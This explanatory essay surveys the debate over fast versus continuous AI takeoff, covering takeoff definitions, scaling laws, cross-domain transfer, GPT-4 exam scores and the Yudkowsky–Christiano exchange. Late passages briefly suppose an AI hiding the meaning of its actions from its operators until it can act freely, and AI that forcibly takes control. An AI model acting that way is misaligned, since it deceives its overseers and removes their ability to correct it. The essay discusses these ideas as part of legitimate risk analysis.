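# Simultaneous gains from general pretraining and the dispute over fast or continuous AI takeoff

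## What fast and continuous takeoff mean

In discussions of the future of AI, *takeoff* is the passage from AI with limited effects on the world to AI that can do nearly all cognitive work, and beyond. People have argued about how abrupt it will be since at least 2008. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a debate that year between the economist Robin Hanson, who expected decades or centuries of piecemeal invention, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected something between a few hours and a few years. Developers now train a single large model on text from almost every field, and the next, larger model is usually better at drafting contracts, writing code and answering medical questions. These simultaneous gains raise the question of whether AI will also reach human level in all these fields together, and so suddenly.

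One side of the dispute expects a *fast takeoff*, one so abrupt that no long period of weaker but still powerful AI comes before it. The other side expects a *continuous takeoff*, in which each level of capability and impact follows a slightly lower one. A continuous takeoff can still be quick, because "continuous" refers to the size of the steps rather than the time they take.

### Training and how to measure it

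*Pretraining* is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large and varied body of data. The model might be given the opening of a court judgment, half a line of a computer program or a paragraph on drug doses, and the training algorithm adjusts it according to how well it predicts the next word. *Post-training* comes later and uses narrower data or reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers or actions. For example, a developer might improve a pretrained model's programming by having it write thousands of programs, running each one against automatic tests and rewarding those that pass. Because post-training can improve one skill more than others, pretraining is the natural place to look for simultaneous gains across many skills.

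*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Tom Davidson, who wrote the *Takeoff speeds report* for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates that one A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, ten thousand chips would take about 116 days to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP.

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations, so raw operations alone don't determine what a training run can achieve. *Effective compute* is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the training algorithms. If a new method halves the operations a given result requires, a run of unchanged size counts double. In a companion essay, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson cites two estimates of how fast efficiency improved on ImageNet, a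 standard test of image recognition. OpenAI found that it doubled every 16 months, and the research group Epoch found that it doubled every 10 months. An *order of magnitude* (OOM) is a factor of ten, so a run with ten times the operations and algorithms ten times as efficient is two orders of magnitude larger in effective compute.

### Three definitions of takeoff speed

The classic definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, measures takeoff by the time machines take to go from human-level intelligence to radical superintelligence. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* gives his categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. But Ajeya Cotra, in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, finds the terms for both endpoints "very slippery", and observes that people who expect artificial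 general intelligence (AGI) within a year or two often have a mild version of it in mind. Someone who measures from a weak system will naturally expect a long wait for superintelligence.

Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) measures takeoff speed by world output instead of calendar time. It defines takeoff as slow if output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year. Of the doublings since the year 0 listed in his *Hyperbolic growth*, the shortest took 15 years and ended in 1975, so even a "slow" takeoff would be the fastest growth the world economy has ever had.

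Davidson generalises the test by dividing each doubling time by the next. If output doubles in 24 years, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. In his historical table, the ratios are between 2 and 3 for the four doublings from 1100 to 1913 and below 2 for every doubling since. The only plausible ratio above 4 is from around the agricultural revolution. The record therefore favours gradual acceleration, but it is limited evidence about AI because no earlier technology could take over most thinking work.

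For his main measure Davidson leaves output aside. His clock starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and stops when no cognitive task is left that it could not readily take over. To make a percentage of tasks meaningful, he weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020:

weight of task T = total dollars people earn while doing T ÷ total dollars people earn

If people worldwide earned $50 trillion, including $500 billion for time spent writing email, email would have a weight of 1%. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their work and could make them within a year if they gave them priority. "Automate" also requires enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone at the task. This measure is closer to the question about law, coding and medicine than the other two are, because it directly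 measures how far apart the first and last tasks lie. Davidson concedes that nobody can straightforwardly measure it today.

### How one future can be both slow and fast

Bostrom measures takeoff from roughly the point where Davidson's measure ends. If AI took fifteen years to go from performing 20% of cognitive tasks to performing all of them, and then a week to reach superintelligence, the takeoff would be slow by Davidson's measure and fast by Bostrom's. It would also be slow by Christiano's test if the economy doubled over a four-year period during those fifteen years.

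Christiano's test can also give a surprising result for a smooth curve. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves steadily but remains such a small part of the economy that its growth hardly shows in total output until very late. A commenter who refers to the 2018 essay as his own, and so is presumably Christiano, works through the arithmetic. He assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is AI output plus human output, and that AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 of human output. Over those four years, AI growth alone nearly doubled the total, and ordinary growth in human output takes it past double, so the takeoff just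 barely counts as slow.

If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output comes earlier, when AI output goes from half to twice human output and the total from 1.5 to 3 times human output. In the four years before, the total grew by about 50%, or by some 70% if human output was growing at 3% a year. No four-year doubling came first, so the takeoff is fast. Both curves are continuous and differ only in their rate of growth. The reply put the chance of a fast takeoff on this test at 40–50%, up from 30% when its author wrote the essay. He placed nearly all of that probability close to the boundary and gave less than 10% to a truly abrupt leap, so two people quoting his numbers could be talking about different things. He also expected humans and AI to be worth more in combination than the simple sum allows, which would slow the takeoff.

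In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, the pseudonymous writer Raemon complains that readers take "slow" to mean a later or longer transition. He weakly expects the reverse, because if AI improves smoothly, useful systems exist earlier and developers can use them to build the next ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* makes the same point with two superimposed graphs, with the "slow" line above the "fast" one throughout. Raemon prefers "smooth" and "sharp", and would accept "continuous".

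### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

*Capability takeoff* is how quickly AI's abilities grow, and *impact takeoff* is how quickly its effects on the world grow. Davidson's measure is of capability takeoff, since it counts what AI could automate, whether or not people actually automate it. Christiano's test is of impact takeoff.

AI capabilities can advance faster than people adopt them. AI might go from being able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years, which is roughly Davidson's guess, while licensing rules, worker resistance and caution spread actual use over ten. Driverless cars are the standard example. Astral Codex Ten reports that Yudkowsky has seriously said AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy one, because a government can delay the cars for years but can't delay the catastrophe in the same way.

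AI's impact can also grow faster than its capabilities. If a company's models improve steadily for several years, but the company keeps the best ones for its own research and then releases superhuman systems to every industry at once, the effects arrive suddenly. In Davidson's extreme case, AI has goals its makers did not intend and regulation keeps it out of the economy, so it has almost no effect until it forcibly takes control.

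Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by how many years' worth of progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robotics, the world would make in each calendar year. On the fast view she describes, AI's cognitive abilities would rise rapidly but smoothly from 2026 through 2029, while physical technology would barely advance for much of that time and then make centuries of progress in months, weeks or days. People inside an AI company would see the smooth rise in abilities, but everyone else would experience the sudden jump in technology. An economy growing at its usual rate is therefore weak evidence about how fast capabilities are improving, and Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* warns that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous abilities do.

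### Whether tasks cross together, and whether they cross suddenly

The opening question contains two questions. For any given task there is a *human-level threshold*, the effective compute at which AI first does that task as well as a human professional. The *compute window* is the range of effective compute, in orders of magnitude, within which most tasks pass their thresholds. One can ask how narrow that window is, that is, whether tasks cross together. One can also ask whether AI approaches each threshold by small improvements or leaps over it. The answers can combine in four ways:

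- Tasks cross together and suddenly. One model writes contracts that a lawyer has to redo, code that breaks and diagnoses that no doctor would act on, and its successor does all of this to a professional standard. Yudkowsky's comparison is with the step from chimpanzees to humans, after which one kind of brain could handle language, mathematics and eventually nuclear engineering.
- Tasks cross together but gradually. The models progress like a trainee who gets better at every subject at once. They manage simple leases, short scripts and common infections first, then harder cases in each field, and they reach the professionals' level in all of them within the same year or two.
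- Tasks cross at different times, each of them suddenly. AlphaGo was a leap beyond earlier programs that played the board game Go, and AlphaFold was a leap in predicting the shapes of proteins. Law could have a day like that in one year and medicine in another.
- Tasks cross at different times and gradually. Chess engines improved along a steady curve and overtook the best players long before any program could draft a usable contract. A forecast in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* is similarly uneven. Its author expects that by the end of 2026 AI will have even odds of completing software tasks that would take a person years or decades, provided the results are cheap and easy to check, yet gives slightly less than a 30% chance to the full automation of AI research by the end of 2028.

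Only the first combination guarantees a fast takeoff. If a thousand tasks each make their jump on a different date, AI's overall ability rises in a thousand small steps, with a long period of strong but less capable AI along the way. Whether the second combination is fast depends on how quickly effective compute grows. A window two orders of magnitude wide takes two years to cross if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and one year if it grows a hundredfold. AI would pass through every intermediate level in both cases, but at the faster rate people would have little time to use each one.

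Pretraining on broad data improves many skills in the same run, so it bears most directly on whether tasks cross the threshold together. Its effect on how suddenly they cross is much less clear, because a run that improves every skill at once may improve each only a little. Yudkowsky still thinks general competence will arrive abruptly, while Christiano expects useful but weaker systems to come first. They and their successors therefore disagree about which of the four combinations (together or separately, suddenly or gradually) pretraining makes likely.

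## How one training run raises many skills

Earlier AI systems gave no reason to expect simultaneous gains. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Go program AlphaZero learned from 140 million games, and OpenAI Five from more than 10,000 years' worth of the video game Dota. Another million games might have made AlphaZero slightly better at Go, but they would have taught it nothing about contracts. Similarly, a network that detects one eye disease in photographs of the retina learns from examples labeled only for that disease, so more of them can't teach it to write code.

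### One set of weights for every subject

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training algorithm then computes the *loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 2.30 if it was one in ten. The algorithm calculates how a small change in each of the model's *weights*, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, would affect the loss, and shifts all of them slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss.

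The average loss covers text from many subjects. The same weights serve all of them, so a change is worth making only if it lowers the loss over the whole mixture. Suppose one change helps the model identify which earlier statement a "therefore" depends on, and this cuts the loss by 0.1 on one token in fifty. Another stores the maximum dose of a particular drug and cuts the loss by 3 on one token in ten million. The first lowers the average by 0.002 and the second by 0.0000003. These numbers are invented, but the real disparity must also be large. Training therefore strongly rewards grammar, inference and the ability to follow a procedure, because these help the model predict court judgments, computer programs and medical pages alike. It also rewards each fact a little, and a larger model that trains for longer can learn more of them.

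Different skills don't always share all of a model's weights. Many models are *mixtures of experts*, in which a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, trained such models with and without code and found that leaving code out substantially changed which experts handled programming questions. One expert in their design processed every token, so the subjects still shared some weights.

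Experiments on small models support the idea that broad training data itself helps. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) left out one dataset at a time and measured the loss on code, mathematics and general knowledge. Leaving out a broad collection of educational web pages raised the loss most on all three. The specialised collections mainly helped their own subjects, although code also helped mathematics. *PreDiff-LM* (2026) reports a similar result using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. A model trained only on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 29 on Wikipedia, 95 on books and 143 on code. With an equal mixture of Wikipedia and web text, the average perplexity over six kinds of text fell from 82 to 48, and perplexity on Wikipedia also improved slightly. That model fills in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one, so it's only an approximate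 guide to the models discussed here.

### What the scaling law predicts

As developers increase training compute, the average loss falls along a smooth curve:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

L is the average loss and C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain however large the run, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can reliably guess the name of the next witness in a trial. A is the reducible loss when C equals 1, and α determines how quickly the reducible loss shrinks as C grows.

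As an example with made-up values, suppose E = 1.5, A = 1 and α = 0.05, and C is compute measured in multiples of a small test run. The test run has a loss of 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. With ten times the compute, the reducible part of the loss (the part above the floor E) is 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, and the total loss is 2.391. With ten thousand times the compute, the reducible part is 0.631 and the total loss is 2.131. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the remaining reducible part, so halving it takes about six tenfold increases. Over the ten-thousandfold increase, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token rises from about 8% to about 12%.

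Real curves of this form can be very accurate. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted one to training runs that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4, and it correctly predicted GPT-4's final loss on code excluded from the training data.

But the law predicts average loss over the text developers choose for testing, and does not predict performance on any one skill. A fall of 0.1 in average loss could mean a fall of 0.1 on every kind of text, or a fall of 1.0 on a tenth of the text and no change elsewhere. A single ability can appear suddenly while the average declines smoothly. To forecast GPT-4's success at writing short Python functions, OpenAI had to fit a separate curve to smaller models' results on that task.

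*Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) tested how well a model's size and total training data predict its scores on particular skills. The study covered 52 openly available models with between 70 million and 20 billion parameters (weights). On two programming benchmarks, size and total data accounted for only 41% and 20% of the variation in scores. Adding the proportions of code, mathematics, books and other material in the training data raised those figures to 92% and 88%. In one family of models, removing code from the training data lowered the exponent that governs how fast more data reduces the loss on programming, from 0.45 to 0.18. With the higher exponent, ten times the data removes about 65% of the loss that more data can remove, compared with about 34% with the lower one. A model can therefore improve at two subjects at very different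 rates in the same run, and the developers' choice of data partly determines those rates.

### Transfer and the transfer gap

*Transfer* is improvement on one kind of data that comes from training on another. Hernandez and colleagues measured it by asking how much data it saves. They trained some models on Python code alone and others on English text first and then Python. They then calculated how much additional Python a model of the first kind would have needed to match one of the second kind. They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and when Python was scarce it followed a simple formula:

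D_T = k · (D_F)^a · N^b

D_F is the number of characters of Python used in the later training, called *fine-tuning*, and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from English to Python, the fitted constants were k = 19,000, a = 0.18 and b = 0.38. In one example, a model with 40 million parameters was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, and its earlier training on English was worth roughly a thousand times that much Python. A model ten times larger would get about 2.4 times as much transfer, about the same gain as from a hundredfold increase in the Python data.

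This matters for professions in which good examples are scarce. Models trained only on a small set of Python programs stopped improving as they grew, while pretrained models of the same sizes continued to improve. A developer with few expert examples can therefore partly make up for the shortage by using a larger general model. I put limited weight on the exact exponents because the researchers tested transfer only to Python. When Python data was plentiful, the smallest models did worse with pretraining than when trained from scratch.

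Pretraining can't make up for everything, and Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, used a formula that separates out the remainder:

L(p, f) = (A · p^(−α) + G) · f^(−β) + E

Here L is the loss on the target task, p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the amount of task-specific data and β determines how quickly that data helps. A, α and E play the same roles as before, with values fitted to each task. As p grows without limit, A · p^(−α) approaches zero, leaving G, the *transfer gap*. This is the part of the shortfall that further pretraining on the same kind of data cannot remove.

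If G is close to zero, a developer can approach the best possible loss through pretraining alone, and compute limits performance. If G is large, only more task data will help, and it may help slowly. For one of Barnett's datasets, β was 0.123, so halving the remaining shortfall would take about 280 times as much task data.

Barnett fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model, saved at 15 stages of pretraining, on five datasets. The gap was 0.17 for new mathematics papers, 0.60 for company emails, 1.31 for a statistics textbook and 2.57 for an encyclopedia of an invented world. By the end of pretraining, the fitted pretraining term for the encyclopedia had fallen to about 0.05, so more of the same pretraining would have helped very little. The fifth dataset, a cat's genome, had a gap of only 0.55 despite looking nothing like ordinary text. Barnett attributes this to the sequence having little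 structure a model could learn, so a small gap doesn't always mean that a useful skill has transferred.

Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023) argues that the gap between intellectual tasks is probably small, because GPT-4 did well on so many of them with little task-specific training. On this view, compute limits the automation of office work more than data does, although some essential tasks may still depend on scarce, high-quality data. The later measurements support this only in part. The gap for an ordinary statistics textbook was half the gap for a fictional world, and all the figures come from one fairly small model. If law, medicine and programming differ as much as these datasets did, more pretraining will improve all three but bring some much closer to expert level than others.

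### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 in 2020 with 175 billion. GPT-2 could continue a news story plausibly for a few paragraphs. GPT-3 could often pick up a new task, such as translation, from a handful of examples in its prompt. To explain why size helped so much, Hernandez and colleagues speculatively estimated that pretraining on text would help a model as large as GPT-3 write Python as much as training on about 370 million characters of Python would, before any fine-tuning on Python.

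Professional exams made the simultaneous gains vivid. In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), researchers found that GPT-3.5 did much better than guessing on the multiple-choice part of the US bar exam but did not pass. A few months later, OpenAI published GPT-4's results on a long list of exams, some of which appear here:

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
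| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 53% | 75% |
| US biology olympiad semifinal (out of 150) | 43 | 87 |
| AP Calculus BC (1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
| Certified Sommelier theory | 58% | 86% |
| LeetCode programming, medium (out of 80) | 8 | 21 |
| LeetCode programming, hard (out of 45) | 0 | 3 |
| GRE Writing (out of 6) | 4 | 4 |
| AP English Literature (1 to 5) | 2 | 2 |
| AMC 10 mathematics contest (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |

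OpenAI did not train GPT-4 specifically for these exams. On the multiple-choice questions, the model did equally well on average before and after post-training with human feedback, which suggests that the ability came mostly from pretraining. The gains were broad but uneven, and GPT-4 made no progress on some writing tests. OpenAI also withheld the model's size and training compute, so outsiders can't tell how far apart the two models are in scale. Without that information, their scores can't show whether the improvement was abrupt or steep but smooth.

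Percentiles can make an improvement look more abrupt than it was. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) compared the two models on an exam for trainee plastic surgeons. GPT-3.5 answered 51% of the questions correctly, which put it in the 3rd percentile of trainees, while GPT-4 answered 78% correctly, which put it in the 97th. Most trainees' scores were close together, so a moderate improvement was enough to overtake nearly all of them.

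A percentile also depends on who else took the exam. OpenAI put GPT-4 at about the 90th percentile on the bar exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced this figure to results from February sittings in Illinois, where most candidates had already failed in July. The same score was at about the 68th percentile among July candidates. Among first-time takers, it was at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays. Among those who passed, Martínez estimated that it was slightly below the median overall and at about the 15th percentile on the essays. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first graded GPT-4's exam reject the lower ranking. The dispute over percentiles doesn't change the rise from 213 to 298 points, although Martínez also questions how the researchers marked the essays. But it weakens the claim that GPT-4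 had reached the level of a good lawyer, especially since the exam tests little of what lawyers do at work.

### Which subjects help one another

More recent experiments show that adding one subject to the training data can help or harm performance on another. Zhao and colleagues assembled about 10 trillion tokens and trained models with and without pure code, meaning programs stripped of comments and explanations. They kept the total amount of text fixed by replacing the code with other subjects. The models trained with code were better at programming, but their mathematics scores were 14% lower on average. The loss was mostly on hard problems, and scores on grade-school arithmetic barely changed. Adding mathematics data improved results on one set of competitive programming problems by 37% but lowered them on a test of reasoning about code by 17%.

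These results seem to conflict with those of Hamidieh and colleagues, who found that code and mathematics reinforce each other. One likely reason is that the two teams defined code differently. Zhao and colleagues kept pages that mix code with explanation in the training data for all their models, and they attribute much of the benefit in earlier studies to such pages. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) reports that a better collection of mathematical web pages also raised programming scores, and attributes this to the millions of code snippets in those pages. Some apparent transfer between subjects may therefore come from training directly on the second subject. Hamidieh and colleagues' evidence also comes mainly from comparing existing models, although they trained small models on mixtures they expected to be good or bad for three tasks and correctly predicted the order each time.

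The losses that Zhao and colleagues measured are trade-offs within a fixed training budget, where adding code means the model sees less of everything else. A developer with ten times the compute can add code without removing any mathematics, so both subjects may still improve from one generation to the next. The trade-offs affect how far apart the subjects are at any given time, and therefore the width of the compute window.

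### Where transfer fails

Shared skills can't supply a fact that appears nowhere in the training data. A model might reason well about contracts but can't know the terms of an unpublished one. The invented encyclopedia is an extreme case, and *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* suggests that missing material may explain some of GPT-3.5's weaker areas of law. A user can often fix this easily by putting the missing document in the prompt. Missing practice is harder to fix. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics or science left a model at roughly 30% on a logic test, while training on logic itself brought it to about 97%. The researchers suspect that pretraining had included too little logic of that kind.

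Physical skills present a larger problem. A surgical manual describes how to tie a suture, but it doesn't record how hard the surgeon pulled or how the tissue moved. Developers can let robots practise in simulation, where data is easy to generate. But Epoch AI notes that many roboticists consider the gap between simulation and reality large and hard to close, and that few people have tried to measure it precisely. The problem matters less for jobs that people can do entirely remotely, which Epoch AI estimates are nearly 40% of jobs in the United States.

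## The case that general competence arrives all at once, and the replies

The argument from simultaneous gains to a fast takeoff runs in six steps:

1. Most cognitive tasks draw on one general ability.
2. Pretraining on broad data raises that ability.
3. Human professionals in every field lie within a narrow band of it.
4. So AI passes the human-level thresholds of most tasks within a narrow compute window.
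5. Effective compute grows fast enough to cross that window in little calendar time.
6. So takeoff is abrupt, with no long period of strong but lesser AI.

The premises come from different people, not all of whom would accept every premise. For example, Yudkowsky, the best-known believer in a fast takeoff, doubted in 2021 that pretraining was raising the right kind of ability.

### Where the premises come from

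*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* describes general intelligence as "whatever it is that lets human brains do astrophysics, category theory, etc.", and adds that evolution never selected for either subject. If brains that evolved for other purposes can do both, the two presumably share some underlying ability. *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers that Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the simpler example that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because any method that works for red cars also works for blue. Yudkowsky holds that gains in different capabilities are highly correlated, and wrote in a 2021 debate with Christiano that "there are in fact ways to eat whole swaths of domains at once."

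In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, gives a reason to expect this of trained systems. He argues that many different training problems teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. "Good capabilities form something like an attractor well", he says, meaning that a system trained hard enough on almost anything will move towards them. He predicts a "sharp left turn", at which an AI starts to work very well far outside its training and masters physics, bioengineering and psychology together. In his view, the AI would not need to improve its own design or be trained specifically for its best feats, just as humans reached the Moon without being bred for rocket engineering.

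The claim that human abilities span a narrow range rests on a comparison with animals. Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain machinery, yet less than a tenth of our effect on the world. If such a small difference separates chimpanzees from nuclear engineers, the differences between professions must be smaller still, and an improving AI would pass them quickly. His other example is AlphaZero, which surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself.

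The premise about pretraining has much weaker support among these writers. Yudkowsky treats the broad gains of language models as at most a hint of what is coming. He did remark that many skills seemed to click at the same time between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but he thought that training at the time "does mass memorization of overlapping shallow patterns", and that GPT-3 was less deeply general than a chimpanzee despite its wide range. He expected the abrupt change to come from a deeper "core of generality", which larger versions of the same models might or might not reach. In a separate exchange with Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds work on AI risk, Yudkowsky was sure that a capable enough AI can climb to superintelligence. He said only "maybe" to the idea that ability will rise steeply at some earlier point with more training time or more processors, and he described that rise and the climb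 to superintelligence as separate events that might coincide.

### From a narrow band to a short time

Even if human professionals do lie in a narrow band of ability, it doesn't follow that AI crosses the band quickly. Suppose the band is H units wide on some scale of general ability, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds g units, and effective compute grows by r orders of magnitude a year. Then

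years to cross the band = H ÷ (g × r)

With H = 2, g = 1 and r = 1, AI crosses the band in two years. Lowering g to 0.25, so that each tenfold increase adds only a quarter of a unit, raises that to eight years. The comparison with chimpanzees is about H and does not determine g. People estimate the resulting window in several ways, and their answers differ by orders of magnitude.

The formula also assumes that every task depends on general ability alone. If medicine requires three extra units because good training examples are scarce, the distance from the first task to the last grows from two units to five, and the time between them grows from two years to five. The transfer gaps that Barnett measured are a reason to expect some such spread.

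### Crossing together without a jump

Safety researchers have split Soares's prediction into separate claims. Claim 1a is that capabilities in different domains generalise at the same time, and claim 1b is that they do so in a discrete jump rather than continuously. Neither entails the other. For example, a model can improve at every subject at once by small steps.

A single missing skill could connect the two claims. The model improves steadily at many things, but it can't put them to use until it acquires one further ability that all of them need. Suppose that reviewing a merger contract, writing a large program and working out a difficult diagnosis each take 100 steps, that the model gets 5% of steps wrong, and that a single uncorrected mistake ruins the job. More legal knowledge would help only with the contract, but the ability to notice and fix mistakes would help with all three:

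| Share of its own mistakes the model fixes | Jobs it completes correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 80% | 37% |
| 90% | 61% |

If one new method took the model from the top row to the bottom, its success would leap by the same amount in all three professions in the same month. If the model instead passed through the middle rows over several generations, its success would still rise steeply, but people could watch it happen. The mechanism therefore produces a jump only when the missing skill itself arrives suddenly.

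Some possible sources of general competence could arrive all at once. A developer can give a model a lasting memory in a single update, and someone may find an explanation of step-by-step reasoning that lets models do much more with the same amount of computation. *Situational awareness*, a model's knowledge that it is an AI and of how its developers train and use it, could help the model plan with skills it already has. Researchers might also find a better way for models to learn from poor-quality data.

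Christiano replies that any skill making so many tasks possible is extremely valuable, so developers will accept slow and expensive systems to get a crude version early. Yudkowsky finds this plausible and grants that the first general system may well be weaker than a human. But he says its makers would then give it a hundred times the compute, and Christiano's argument doesn't guarantee that it would still take years to become dangerous.

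### Chimpanzees and humans

Nearly everyone in this dispute returns to human evolution, because it is the only known case of general intelligence appearing. Soares points out that humans, using machines, pulled sharply ahead of other animals on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. Yudkowsky argues that natural selection adds only a modest number of genes at a time, yet the brain it shaped for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals could also handle metallurgy and nuclear physics. He concludes that some small changes to a mind must add competence in many fields at once.

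Christiano replies that evolution selected for the survival and reproduction of individuals, and that progress by that measure was smooth. The ability to build a technological civilisation, which makes humans powerful, was a by-product, and by-products can change abruptly. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance, because Christiano gives a reason why AI might differ from evolution but doesn't say what curve AI will follow instead.

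*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, by Richard Ngo, examines Christiano's reply, focusing on culture, the ability to learn from others and build on what they knew. Ngo gives a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. He counts a change as simple if perhaps 100,000 years of moderate selection could produce it. He gives only a 30% chance that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. They may spend years looking in the wrong direction while the potential for a sudden gain builds up. Ngo nevertheless moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, partly because he wasn't confident that these were the right questions.

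If the step from chimpanzees to culture was easy, that could support both sides. Christiano can take it as proof that evolution wasn't selecting for intelligence, while Yudkowsky can take it as proof that a small change produces an enormous gain in ability. Deciding between them would require knowing whether animals bred for intelligence from the start would have improved smoothly. Ngo leans slightly towards no, and nobody can run the experiment.

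One explanation Ngo considers is that culture is of little use until a species can copy skills accurately. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill lasts for an average of 1 ÷ (1 − p) learners, counting the one who gets it wrong. Raising p from 90% to 95% doubles that number from 10 to 20, and raising it to 99% takes it to 100. A small, steady improvement in copying makes culture much more useful. Ngo gives a 40% chance that something like this is the main reason other animals lack advanced culture. But a commenter on his essay objected that catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house. Each skill might take hold abruptly while the number of skills grows gradually.

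Learners also differ in what they start with. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, so the first species to pass on its knowledge gained a large new source of ability. Language models start with an enormous stock of human writing, so they can't repeat that gain. Ngo's critics make a related point about selection with the example of a physicist who takes up abstract algebra. Someone who measured only her algebra would see a sudden leap, although her general mathematical ability had been growing for years.

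The analogy is good evidence that one kind of mind can serve many fields, which supports the idea that AI will become competent at many tasks together. It is much weaker evidence about how long this will take, since the answer depends on whether one counts genes, years or computation. Ten thousand years is a short time in evolution but a long time in AI development. A comment in the exchange between Tallinn and Yudkowsky adds that humans seem to be right at the threshold of general intelligence, which limits how sharp that threshold can be, because evolution would probably have skipped past a very narrow one.

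### Many tools or one ability

Hanson rejects the first item on the list. He thinks ability consists of many separate tools and a lot of specific content, so a program gets better at law by acquiring legal methods and knowledge, and no single discovery improves everything. He also expected the first AIs to be uploads, or software copies of human brains, according to Astral Codex Ten. Machine learning has progressed much faster than brain copying, so his overall view now gets less attention and Christiano has become the main defender of gradual takeoff.

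Yudkowsky considers Hanson's position refuted, above all by GPT-3. A single model that can write code, translate and answer medical questions is strong evidence against the idea that each field needs its own separately built software. But GPT-3 got its range from a vast amount of human writing, so it is weaker evidence against Hanson's claim that content matters. Hamidieh and colleagues' finding that programming scores depend strongly on the mix of training data fits that claim quite well. If content matters that much, one training run can still improve many skills, but models will reach human level earlier in subjects with plentiful data.

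Christiano's view is compatible with the existence of a general ability. He accepts that the same methods serve most applications of AI, but disputes how quickly systems will pass through the human range. He expects AI's output in any given field to become comparable to people's at some point, and estimates that AI would then take about a year, rather than weeks, to double its impact. Yudkowsky's Go example seems to weaken this view less than it might appear to, because a day of self-play is the length of one training run, whereas Go programs as a group had spent years at human amateur level. Christiano adds that individual programmers had often written the strong Go programs, and that the leap came when a large laboratory began spending heavily. He expects fewer such leaps in fields where many companies already spend as much as they can.

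### Whether a slightly worse system comes first, and whether it matters

Christiano's central argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already change the world. He bases this on investors' incentives. If an investor can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worthwhile six months earlier to raise half as much for an AI that could merely transform it.

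Yudkowsky grants that a precursor will exist but denies that it must have much effect. Nobody released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers' prototypes were not aircraft that flew 80% slower. An AI's environment can also contain thresholds. An AI has reason to do nothing suspicious while it can hide only 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators, but it is free to act once it can hide everything.

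Yudkowsky's most mathematical example is the nuclear chain reaction. A reactor's multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. At 0.999, a thousand neutrons dwindle to about 370 after a thousand generations. At 1.001, they grow to about 2,700, and after ten thousand generations there are nearly 22 million. A 0.2% change in the factor is enough to turn decline into explosive growth, and Yudkowsky expects something similar when AI begins to improve AI.

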